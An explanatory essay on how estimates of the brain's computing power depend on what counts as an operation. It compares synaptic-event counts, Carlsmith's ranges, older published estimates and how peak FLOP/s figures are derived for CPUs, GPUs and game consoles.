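# Does a neuron's fixed computation count as an operation? How the answer changes estimates of the brain's computing power

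## Neurons, operations and the question in dispute

Researchers who estimate the human brain's computing power usually express it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Because no instrument measures that number in a brain, they count some event in the nervous system, most often the arrival of an electrical pulse at a junction between two nerve cells, and decide how many arithmetic operations each event is worth. Critics doubt that a neuron's activity and a processor's arithmetic are quantities of the same kind, as this method assumes. A neuron computes only the function its biology gives it, while a programmer can use a processor's arithmetic unit on any numbers, for any purpose.

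The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when available computers would match the brain in hardware. Carlsmith (2020) revisited such estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His colleague there, Ajeya Cotra, was using brain-based figures to estimate when training different kinds of AI system would become feasible.

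### From one spike to the next

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect its input, and a long fibre called the axon carries its output away from the cell body. A branch of one neuron's axon meets another neuron's dendrite at a synapse, where a very thin gap separates them.

When neuron A fires, it produces a spike, a brief jump in the voltage across its membrane, which travels down the axon and into the axon's branches. At each ending the spike lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross the gap to neuron B and bind to its receptors. Channels in B's membrane open, charged atoms flow through, and B's voltage moves a little towards or away from firing. The synaptic weight is the expected size of that effect.

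A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse, and it is the most common unit in estimates of brain compute. It counts even if the synapse releases no neurotransmitter, as often happens. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) assumed that half of all arriving spikes fail to trigger a release.

A single event has little effect. In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018) built computer models of six cells from the human temporal cortex. In these models, one excitatory synapse raised the voltage by about 13 millivolts at the tiny spine where it sat, but by only about 0.3 millivolts at the cell body. Around 134 of the roughly 30,000 excitatory synapses on each cell had to act at the same moment to give the cell an even chance of firing. Once B's voltage crosses the threshold, B produces a spike, which travels to all the synapses that B makes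 on other cells. Lennie's average for the human cortex is 17,500 such synapses per cell.

A neuron's input-output function is the rule by which the timing and location of incoming spikes determine its outgoing spikes. The simplest model, the point neuron, adds up weighted inputs at a single point and fires at a threshold. It therefore ignores where on the dendrites inputs arrive. In Eyal and colleagues' models, about 20 synapses acting together on one branch could set off a local surge in that branch, so the location of inputs matters as well as their number. The function also changes over a lifetime, because each synapse's weight changes with the activity of the two cells it connects and because synapses form and disappear.

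### Operations, and who chooses them

An operation is a step from inputs to an output that an analyst treats as basic. For computers that run AI, analysts usually choose the FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers (numbers stored in a form like scientific notation). A chip performs each FLOP through many simpler logical steps, so what counts as one operation is a convention even in electronics. A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and engineers usually count it as two FLOP. The computation in artificial neural networks consists mostly of MACs, since each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the products.

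The point neuron resembles such a unit, which is the basis for the usual conversion between synapses and arithmetic. As Carlsmith pointed out, though, a spike either arrives or does not. The multiplication is therefore by one or zero, so the model only has to add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. If each input represents a firing rate, the model does need the whole MAC, but a rate takes several spikes to express, so the arithmetic per spike plausibly stays below two FLOP. The arithmetic also does not have to be very precise. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, whereas most of the estimates Carlsmith collected put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

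The plus key on a basic pocket calculator uses a fixed-function circuit, meaning hardware that computes one built-in function and that software cannot change. Its user can add any two numbers with it but cannot make it sort a list of names. A laptop can do both, because its processor follows instructions that a programmer writes. Its operations are freeform, meaning that the programmer chooses their inputs, order and purpose. The same multiplier can be used for a tax return one second and a video the next. A neuron leaves even less open to choice than the calculator does, because its inputs come from whichever cells have synapses on it rather than from a user.

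### The formula and its inputs

Most estimates come from a single multiplication:

**FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event**

The first two factors give the number of synaptic events per second, because a synapse receives one event each time its sending neuron fires. The average firing rate should give more weight to neurons with more outgoing synapses, but Carlsmith used the plain average, which is close enough if neurons that fire often have about as many outgoing synapses as those that fire rarely. With Carlsmith's preferred inputs of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the brain handles between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. At one FLOP per event, that is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give different totals. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for AI forecasting,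 lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons does not appear directly in the formula, but people multiply it by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron to get a synapse total. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, which Goriely calculated supports a true average between 61 and 73 billion. There is no clear explanation for the gap. It hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because the full range of 61 to 99 billion spans a factor of 1.6, while the usual range for each of the other inputs spans a factor of ten or more.

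Synapses are harder to count than cells. They measure a few hundred nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Lennie's figures for density and volume imply 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. A count in five young men's brains, cited in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, found about half as many, 1.6 × 10¹⁴. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* puts the number of dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit, at about 10¹⁴. Estimates for the rest of the brain are closer to guesswork, and AI Impacts could say only that the cortex holds between a third and most of the brain's synapses. A whole-brain total of 10¹⁵, the top of the usual range, seems unlikely because it requires both Lennie's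 high cortical figure and the lowest of those shares.

Older estimates erred most on the firing rate. Several assumed about 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the average rate is far below that. Electrodes tend to miss cells that seldom fire, and AI Impacts concluded from a review of recordings that around 90 per cent of neurons may fire too rarely to be detected.

Lennie avoided this bias by working from energy use. Glucose measurements show how much ATP, the molecule that powers cells, is available to the cortex. Lennie subtracted the ATP needed for general upkeep and for holding cells at their resting voltage, then divided the rest by the roughly 2.2 billion ATP molecules needed to pump the displaced ions back after each spike. The result was an average of 0.16 spikes per second for each of the 19 billion cortical neurons. When Lennie set the uncertain parameters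 so that spikes needed little energy, the average rose to 0.94. An average of 13 would take more energy than the entire body normally uses, which rules out an average of 100.

Recordings from people tend to show higher rates than Lennie's best estimate. Katlowitz (2025) reports averages of 1.6 spikes per second in the hippocampus and 2.5 in the temporal cortex of surgical patients, but just over half of the signals combined several cells that the electrode could not separate, which inflates the rate per cell. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* lists 0.1 to 1.4 as typical for the human cortex, with occasional reports of 4 to 7. A review cited in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* concluded that most evidence points to a long-tailed distribution that peaks just below one spike per second. In such a distribution,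 a few very active cells pull the mean above the peak, and the formula uses the mean. Carlsmith's ceiling of 1 may therefore be slightly low. AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 seems safer, though the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The synapse count and the firing rate also constrain each other. Lennie estimates that just over half the energy used by a spike is spent at the synapses that receive it, so a brain with more synapses per neuron can sustain fewer spikes on the same energy. Multiplying the top of one range by the top of the other therefore probably overestimates the rate of synaptic events. Lennie's figures for the two give about 5 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second for the cortex.

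No measurement gives the remaining factor, the number of operations per synaptic event, and choosing a value partly means deciding what counts as an operation. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), allows 1 to 100 FLOP per event. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* treats the event as equivalent to one analog multiplication, or at most a handful of operations.

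### Three questions inside one number

The number of operations depends on which biological event is the unit. When a neuron fires once, an analyst who counts spikes records one event, while an analyst who counts arrivals at synapses records 17,500, using Lennie's average. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, performs a thousand updates per second for a synapse that receives perhaps one event in that time. Carlsmith's test for including a process was whether it affects the signals that one cell sends to others, so chemistry that never alters those signals can be left out, however intricate it is. Neuroscientists can in principle settle this part of the dispute, but at present nobody can measure a neuron's full input-output function in a living brain.

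People who agree on the synaptic event as the unit can still disagree about whether it is comparable to a freeform operation. A synapse passes its own weight, with some noise, to its own target cell whenever its sending neuron fires, and nobody can give it two other numbers to combine. Critics infer that a total of synaptic events and a chip's FLOP/s rating measure different things. Defenders answer that engineers rate a chip by the operations it can perform, regardless of how well a program uses them, and that brains should be rated the same way. More data about synapses would not end this argument, because the two sides disagree about what the unit is for.

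One can count what a neuron does or what a computer would need to replace it. Carlsmith did the latter, and stated that the estimates do not assume the brain performs anything like a FLOP. Carlsmith's report illustrates the aim with a bridge. Someone who wants to build a brick bridge, and knows of only one existing bridge, made of steel, can work out how many bricks would replace that steel. Finding that 100,000 bricks are enough would not show that 100,000 are necessary, since a cleverer design might use far fewer.

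Carlsmith found that "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" makes little sense until somebody says what the equivalence is for. The phrase can mean the computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, in a brain-like way, or with a system that engineers could find by training and design. It can also rest on some other analogy with human-made computers. These meanings may give different numbers. Even two people who both want to know how much computation would be needed to replace the brain can estimate it differently. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method starts with the computation used by a program that already does the job of some part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain.

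Someone who denies that a synaptic event is equivalent to a freeform operation can still use Carlsmith's figure. A person deciding how large a computer to build needs to know how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, whether or not neurons perform operations.

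## How the total changes with the unit counted

Suppose a brain has 10¹¹ neurons that fire once a second on average, and each neuron has 1,000 synapses, for a total of 10¹⁴ synapses. Counting one operation per spike gives 10¹¹ operations per second. Counting one per synaptic event gives 10¹⁴, and counting one per synapse per millisecond gives 10¹⁷. The highest total is a million times the lowest for the same brain.

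The table carries this example through four units. Its last column replaces the round figures with Carlsmith's ranges for synapses and firing rates.

| Unit counted | Calculation for the example brain | Total per second | Total over the wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per spike | 10¹¹ neurons × 1 spike | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| One operation per synaptic event | 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 event | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
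| 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event | 10¹⁴ events × 1 to 100 FLOP | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| One operation per synapse per millisecond | 10¹⁴ synapses × 1,000 steps | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |

Counting spikes treats everything a neuron does with its inputs as one step, so a cell with 10,000 synapses counts no more than a cell with ten. John von Neumann counted this way in his 1958 estimate, which Carlsmith includes in a review of older figures. He assumed 10¹⁰ nerve cells, each taking in about 14 distinct signals per second, and arrived at roughly 10¹¹ bits per second. Such a count underestimates the arithmetic, because even a point neuron needs an addition for each incoming spike.

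Counting synaptic events multiplies the total by the number of synapses per neuron, 1,000 to 10,000, and assumes that every arrival takes the same amount of computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts these events without calling them arithmetic. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a network, and the estimate for the brain is 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. AI Impacts converted this to FLOP/s using the ratio found in a few real computers, about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, each link takes nearly 600 FLOP, and the brain's total is between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in computers, so it is weak evidence about synapses.

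The count per millisecond comes from simulations with fixed time steps. It exceeds the count of synaptic events by the ratio of steps to spikes, which is again 1,000 to 10,000. The total therefore depends partly on the step the programmer chooses. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond would make it ten times larger for the same brain activity.

### The price of one synaptic event

The low end of the range of 1 to 100 FLOP is the single addition of a synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith set the high end by considering what that addition leaves out.

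Among other things, the count leaves out the randomness of neurotransmitter release. A faithful model would have to draw a random number to decide whether each spike triggers a release. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected this to take little computation because the odds seem to follow a simple distribution, and most network models ignore the randomness altogether. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in computationally complex ways.

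The simple model also leaves out how the response changes over time. The channels at a synapse open and close over some milliseconds, so the voltage in the receiving cell rises and fades gradually instead of jumping. Rahul Sarpeshkar, in the 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, allowed 40 FLOP per event for this response, which he took to last 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith chose 100 as the upper figure to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for whatever else the simple model misses, so the hundredfold range mostly reflects uncertainty about what the model leaves out.

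Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepted the same two limits and leaned towards the upper one. His best guess in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* was 10 to 100 FLOP per event. He could imagine a synapse whose effect depends on its recent spikes, the concentrations of different ions, and which neuromodulators (chemicals that change how groups of cells respond) are present. Such a synapse would resemble a small machine with dozens of internal states. The estimate depends on how often a program would have to recompute those states. Slowly changing states add little computation per millisecond, however many there are, so only influences that need recalculating at about every spike raise the estimate much. Marblestone expected that a model could simplify or leave out the response to which Sarpeshkar assigned 40 FLOP.

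Marblestone thought that thousands of FLOP per event would be "very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms for computing and each is noisy. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and he put a substantive probability on his estimates resting on some basic confusion.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives a lower estimate. It starts from Carlsmith's figures, narrows the rate to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, and allows at most one FLOP per event. Byrnes bases this partly on a proposed account of what synapses and dendrites do in one common type of cortical cell, which Byrnes reads as a few logical ANDs and ORs. A chip performs those with far less circuitry than a FLOP. Byrnes strongly suspects that the same structures do other things too, so the example suggests but doesn't establish that each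 event should count for few FLOPs. Carlsmith's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is 1,000 times Byrnes's 10¹⁴. A factor of 10 comes from the number of events, which is a biological question, and a factor of 100 from the number of FLOPs assigned to each.

### Whether a silent synapse computes anything

At one spike per second, a synapse receives no spike in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. Estimates based on synaptic events count no operations during that time.

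Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that counting only a neuron's firings is a serious mistake, because the neuron also computes when the result is not to fire. They compare it to estimating a file's size by counting its 1s, or a classifier's workload by counting the positive examples it finds. Since a neuron can fire about 100 times a second but fires about once a second on average, they conclude that event-based estimates are too low by a factor of about 100. Jacob Cannell disagrees, arguing that a neuron that does not fire computes nothing significant. He compares the brain to multiplication with sparse matrices, which are tables of mostly zeros. A good program for multiplying them does work only for the nonzero entries.

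One way to test the two positions is to write down what a simple simulated neuron does in each time step:

**new voltage = old voltage × decay + sum over all synapses of (weight × 1 or 0)**

The program multiplies each synapse's weight by 1 if a spike has just arrived there and by 0 if the synapse is silent. It then sums the products and compares the voltage with the threshold. In the example brain, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives one spike per millisecond on average. A clocked simulation processes all 1,000 synapses in each step, and in a typical step 999 of the products are zero. An event-driven simulation keeps a list of arriving spikes and does only the one addition needed for the spike that arrived. Both reach the same voltage. A program therefore needs to do no arithmetic for a silent synapse as long as its weight stays fixed, so Cannell is right about synapses.

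Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a neuron requires computation even when it doesn't fire. Its voltage keeps decaying between spikes, and a program that advances in fixed steps has to compare that voltage with the threshold at every step. But this work grows with the number of neurons, not the number of synapses. One multiplication by the decay factor updates what remains of all earlier inputs, if those inputs fade at the same rate, so the program doesn't have to process the synapses again. With 10¹¹ neurons each making 100 decisions a second, the brain makes 10¹³ decisions per second. An analyst should add the operations needed for these decisions to those needed for the synaptic events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead multiply the synaptic total by 100, which would be correct only if each decision required processing all of the neuron's synapses again.

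A 2009 cortical simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, already split the work this way, updating neurons at every time step and synapses only when spikes arrived. To skip the zeros from synapses that receive no spike, a program must track where each spike is going, and much existing hardware multiplies by zero anyway. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem rather than a feature of what the brain does.

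Silence carries information, because a cell that receives no spike behaves differently from one that does, just as a 0 in a file differs from a 1. But a program can store a file that is almost all 0s as a list of the positions of the 1s. Although each entry takes more than one bit, the list is much shorter than the file. A classifier is a better comparison, because it does as much computation on the examples it rejects as on those it accepts. However, that comparison applies to the neuron's decision whether to fire, not to each of its inputs.

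The argument for skipping silent synapses depends on nothing else at the synapse needing an update between spikes, and there are three places where that may fail:

- **Dendritic branches.** If a neuron has 100 branches and each transforms its own inputs in a way that needs recalculating every millisecond, the neuron performs 100 such calculations in the time it takes to receive one spike. Carlsmith concedes that this could raise a budget by a factor of 100 or more.
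- **Learning.** Some models give a synapse hidden variables that go on changing after a spike has passed. If every synapse needs even one FLOP per millisecond for this, the total returns to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- **Electrical synapses.** Some neurons connect through channels that pass current directly from cell to cell, with or without a spike. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, told Open Philanthropy that one can model such a connection as a synapse that updates at every step. With millisecond steps, these connections would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses to keep their updates from dominating the count. Textbooks describe them as much rarer, without saying by how much.

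All three questions are about particular mechanisms, and none of them justifies a blanket factor of 100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start with Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and multiply it by this factor and by another of about 1,000, which gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹. The second factor accounts for the complexity of real neurons and is based on a study that used a deep network to imitate one neuron. Without the factor of 100, their method gives 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹.

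### Neurons, learning and the rest of the budget

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate has to cover synaptic events and add separate sums for neurons' firing decisions, learning, and the brain's other ways of signalling.

Neurons are at least a thousand times fewer than synapses, so their share might seem negligible. It is not, because in most models a neuron needs an update every millisecond while a synapse waits a second or more for its next spike. The two differences roughly cancel. How much each update costs depends on the model of the neuron, and Carlsmith compared several, taking most of the costs from a 2004 survey by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich:

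- The simplest kind of unit in artificial networks passes its summed input through one cheap function. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, 10¹¹ of them need 10¹³ FLOP/s.
- Izhikevich's own model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns seen in real cells. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, follows the flow of different ions through the membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

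Carlsmith thought a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron was more than the brain's tasks require and used it as the ceiling. Giving every neuron its own deep network would bring the total to about 10²¹. The length of the time step remains a weak point in these estimates. Some simulations of large networks have needed steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce the synchronisation between cells correctly, while Eliasmith's models recognise written numbers with steps of one millisecond. The total could also be lower than any of these figures suggest. Christiano proposed letting inputs accumulate over many steps and then calculating all at once which spikes the neuron would have produced. Sarpeshkar appears to count a firing decision only when the neuron fires.

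Carlsmith found no agreed model of learning, so looked at how much computation the known models require. Rules that strengthen a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it connects take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. In a more elaborate theory by Benna and Fusi, each synapse contains several variables that change at different speeds, which might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Structural growth adds very little computation because it is slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines appeared or vanished over two weeks. Carlsmith again settled on 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, and named learning as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

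He thinks the remaining signals add little, mainly because they are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, so they would at most double the total if each took as much computation to model as a neuron. Neuropeptides, a class of larger signalling molecules, spread through the tissue to whole populations of cells, and it may take about 400 spikes at one nerve ending to release a single packet of them.

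Carlsmith estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s each for synaptic events, firing decisions and learning. The three upper limits add up to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he worked to the nearest power of ten and kept 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as the range for the whole. He considered it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. The agreement between the three ranges is not evidence of precision, because each upper limit comes from a decision about how much unexplained biology to allow for.

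### Older estimates, sorted by unit

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) proposed counting synapse operations because he thought the units computer makers used at the time, mips (millions of instructions per second) and megaflops, did not quite suit the brain. With 10¹⁵ synapses each operating ten times a second, the total was 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. A second calculation, based on the energy a spike uses as it travels, gave about 2 × 10¹⁵.

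Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark later multiplied the same kinds of quantities but called the results calculations or FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar also multiplied by about 50 FLOP per event, which included the 40 for the synapse's response, at least 10 for learning and one for applying the weight. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions between inputs in the dendrites. The table takes its inputs from the passages Carlsmith quotes. Its last column applies each author's count per event to the example brain, with 10¹⁴ synapses and one spike per second, so that any remaining difference comes from the unit.

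| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Published total | Total for the example brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | about 50 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |

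Merkle's, Tegmark's and Kurzweil's 1999 estimates would be identical if they used the same biological assumptions. Merkle's and Kurzweil's published totals nearly agree only by coincidence, because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and Kurzweil a firing rate twenty times as high. Kurzweil's 2005 estimate uses the same synapse count and firing rate as his 1999 one, but counts 1,000 calculations per event instead of one. This makes it 500 times larger, and would have made it 1,000 times larger if he had not rounded. At one spike per second, even the 2005 estimate falls to 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range. Kurzweil offered the 2005 figure of 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality. Since his 1,000 calculations cover dendrites, Marblestone's doubts about thousands of FLOP inside a synapse do not directly count against it.

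The chip designer Carver Mead made a similar estimate in 1990, but it does not fit in the table because its total does not match its inputs. He described 10¹⁶ synapses, each receiving about ten pulses a second, which makes 10¹⁷ pulses a second. He gave the total as 10¹⁶ "complex operations" per second.

The largest published figures come from modeling something smaller than the synaptic event. In 2002, Paul Thagard estimated 10²¹ calculations per second by counting interactions between proteins. In 2015, Tim Dettmers estimated 10²¹ FLOP/s by treating each neuron as a small convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, with separate filters for the branches of its dendrites.

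In a 2008 study of what it would take to emulate a brain, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Their estimates were 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that follows only the average activity of groups of neurons, 10¹⁸ for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10²⁵ for a model that includes the cell's metabolism, and 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The figure for spiking neurons counts an update to every synapse each millisecond, and Carlsmith points out that Sandberg and Bostrom's method should have given 10¹⁹.

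The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by 28 powers of ten because they rest on different assumptions about how much detail a model needs to behave like a brain, not because anyone disputes how many synapses or molecules a brain contains. Experiments could in principle settle how much detail is needed. In an informal poll, most of Sandberg and Bostrom's colleagues at a workshop on brain emulation expected the answer to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, though people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample. The computing power required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million.

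## How operations are counted on programmable and fixed-function chips

A chip's operations should be easier to count than a brain's, because chip designers know what every circuit does and how often it can run. But companies have published peak FLOP/s figures for the PlayStation 3's graphics chip that differ by a factor of nine. The larger figure very probably includes arithmetic in fixed-function circuits, which programmers can't redirect to other work. Engineers have therefore already had to decide whether to include fixed-function work in a FLOP/s total, and their answers have varied with what they wanted the total for.

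### What a programmer can change

A CPU (central processing unit), the main processor in a laptop, gives a programmer the most freedom. A graphics processor (GPU) runs the same program on thousands of numbers at once, using many small arithmetic units called shaders. Many GPUs also contain matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. A programmer supplies the matrices, but the unit can only multiply them and add up the results.

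An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a grid of small logic blocks with switchable wiring, so an engineer can load a new circuit onto it after it leaves the factory. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has a permanent circuit. Some ASICs can still run a limited range of programs, while others do a single job. Writers who doubt that neurons perform freeform operations sometimes compare the brain to one of these two kinds of ASIC.

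| Hardware | What a programmer can change | What engineers usually count |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | The whole sequence of instructions | Instructions, or only the floating-point ones |
| GPU shaders | The program that all the units run | Additions and multiplications at peak speed |
| Matrix unit | The numbers in the matrices | MACs, at two operations each |
| FPGA | The circuit, between one job and the next | Arithmetic in the circuit loaded at the time |
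| Single-purpose ASIC | Whatever settings the designers left open | Arithmetic done for the job, or finished results per second |

FLOP/s fits the second and third rows best. On a CPU, most of the work may not be floating-point arithmetic. Microsoft reported in Xbox Wire's *Xbox 360 vs. PS3 (Part 2 of 4)* that about 10 to 30 per cent of the instructions executed in new games were floating-point. The rest moved data, handled whole numbers or chose which instruction came next. Microsoft had a reason to play down floating-point capacity, because the rival console had more of it, but most of the instructions in most everyday software are not floating-point.

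On an FPGA, the count depends on the design an engineer has loaded. In August 2026, the chip-design company Architect Labs announced that its AI accelerator, Redwood, was running on an FPGA. The same FPGA could instead hold a circuit that uses no multipliers, and its FLOP/s would then be zero.

### How a peak figure is made

The number on a GPU's specification sheet usually comes from multiplication, not from a measurement:

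**peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × clock rate × 2**

The clock rate is the number of steps each unit takes per second. The factor of 2 appears because a unit can complete one MAC, which counts as two operations, in each step. Microsoft's specification for its games console, *Xbox Series X*, lists the GPU at 12 trillion FLOP/s and 1.825 billion steps per second. *Inside Xbox Series X* lists 3,328 active shaders, and 3,328 × 1.825 billion × 2 is 12.1 trillion. The PlayStation 4's rating works the same way. A slide in PC Watch's *PlayStation 4(PS4) Compute on GPU* lists 1,152 multiply-add units at 800 million steps per second, which gives 1.84 trillion FLOP/s.

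Even this simple formula requires a choice about which operations to count. Nvidia's 8800 GTX graphics card had 128 units running at 1.35 billion steps per second. Counting a multiply-add as two operations per step gives a peak of 345.6 billion FLOP/s, but the hardware could sometimes issue an extra multiplication alongside the multiply-add. *8800GTX:345GFlops or 518GFlops?*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, calculates that including this third operation raises the peak to 518.4 billion, though one contributor noted that programs had trouble using it.

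Precision changes the figure much more. Units that handle shorter numbers need less circuitry, so more of them fit on a chip. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU used for AI, has a peak of about 67 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 990 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic in its matrix units. According to a reader's comment on OSnews, 64-bit arithmetic slowed the PlayStation 3's main processor by a factor of ten. A brain estimate in FLOP/s can therefore be compared with a chip only if its precision is given. If 8-bit arithmetic is enough for a synapse, as Carlsmith guessed, a GPU's 32-bit rating greatly understates how much of a brain the chip could replace.

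Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit matrix rating of about 1,980 trillion for the H200, twice the figure above. The higher rating assumes sparsity, meaning that a programmer has set two of every four weights in a network to zero in a pattern the hardware recognises. The chip skips those weights and finishes in half the time, but the rating still includes the skipped multiplications. With both sparsity and 8-bit numbers, the advertised peak is about 3,960 trillion, almost 60 times the 32-bit figure for the same GPU.

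A program's utilisation is the share of a chip's peak that it achieves. Programs rarely reach any of these peaks, partly because the factor of 2 applies only when a program needs a multiplication followed by an addition. In *GTX280/GT200 GPU Can you really reach 1TFLOP/s?*, another discussion on Nvidia's forum, a contributor calculated that a program using only single additions or multiplications on the 8800 GTX would reach at most 172.8 billion FLOP/s. An even mix would reach about 260 billion, half of the more generous peak. That calculation assumes that arithmetic limits the program's speed. Utilisation falls further if the units have to wait for data.

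A peak rating measures capacity, regardless of whether the operations are useful or whether any program can keep all the units busy. But it normally covers only operations that a programmer can command. For example, according to GameSpot's *Here's How Many TFLOPs PS5 Has*, PlayStation 5 architect Mark Cerny defined a teraflop (a trillion FLOP/s) in his presentation of the console as "the computational capability of the vector ALU", the programmable arithmetic unit in the GPU.

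### Fixed-function work in console ratings

Sony had used a broader count fifteen years earlier. When Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) announced the PlayStation 3, it gave 218 billion FLOP/s for the main processor, Cell, and 1.8 trillion for the graphics chip, RSX. The console's total was 2 trillion. Sony did not publish the calculations behind these numbers, but outsiders could try to reconstruct them.

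In the forum thread *Xbox 360 1 Teraflop of Performance Explained*, one contributor counted 12 FLOP per step for Cell's main core and 8 for each of its seven smaller cores. At 3.2 billion steps per second, that comes to 217.6 billion FLOP/s, which rounds to Sony's figure. The same method did not reproduce Sony's figure for RSX. The programmable part of that chip has 8 units that process the corners of shapes, at 10 FLOP per step each, and 24 that compute the colours of pixels, at 16 FLOP per step each. Together they came to 255 billion FLOP/s. Including some smaller arithmetic units raised the total to about 400 billion, which left 1.4 trillion of Sony's figure unexplained.

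Microsoft reached a similar result with a different calculation in Xbox Wire's *Xbox 360 vs. PS3 (Part 3 of 4)*. It started from Sony's claim of 51 billion dot products per second (a dot product multiplies two short lists of numbers pairwise and adds the results). It subtracted the share it attributed to Cell and inferred that RSX could perform 52 operations per step, each on four numbers. The programmable total was 52 × 4 × 2 × 550 million, or 228.8 billion FLOP/s. Microsoft had an obvious interest in a low number, and its calculation rests on guesses about an unreleased chip. But Nvidia, which had helped to develop RSX, later used an even lower number. It rated the PlayStation 3 at 192 billion FLOP/s for pixel work in a comparison reported in Trusted Reviews' *Nvidia announces Tegra K1 processor offering desktop graphics on mobile*. The forum's calculation for the pixel units gives exactly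 that figure if the clock runs at 500 million steps per second instead of the announced 550 million.

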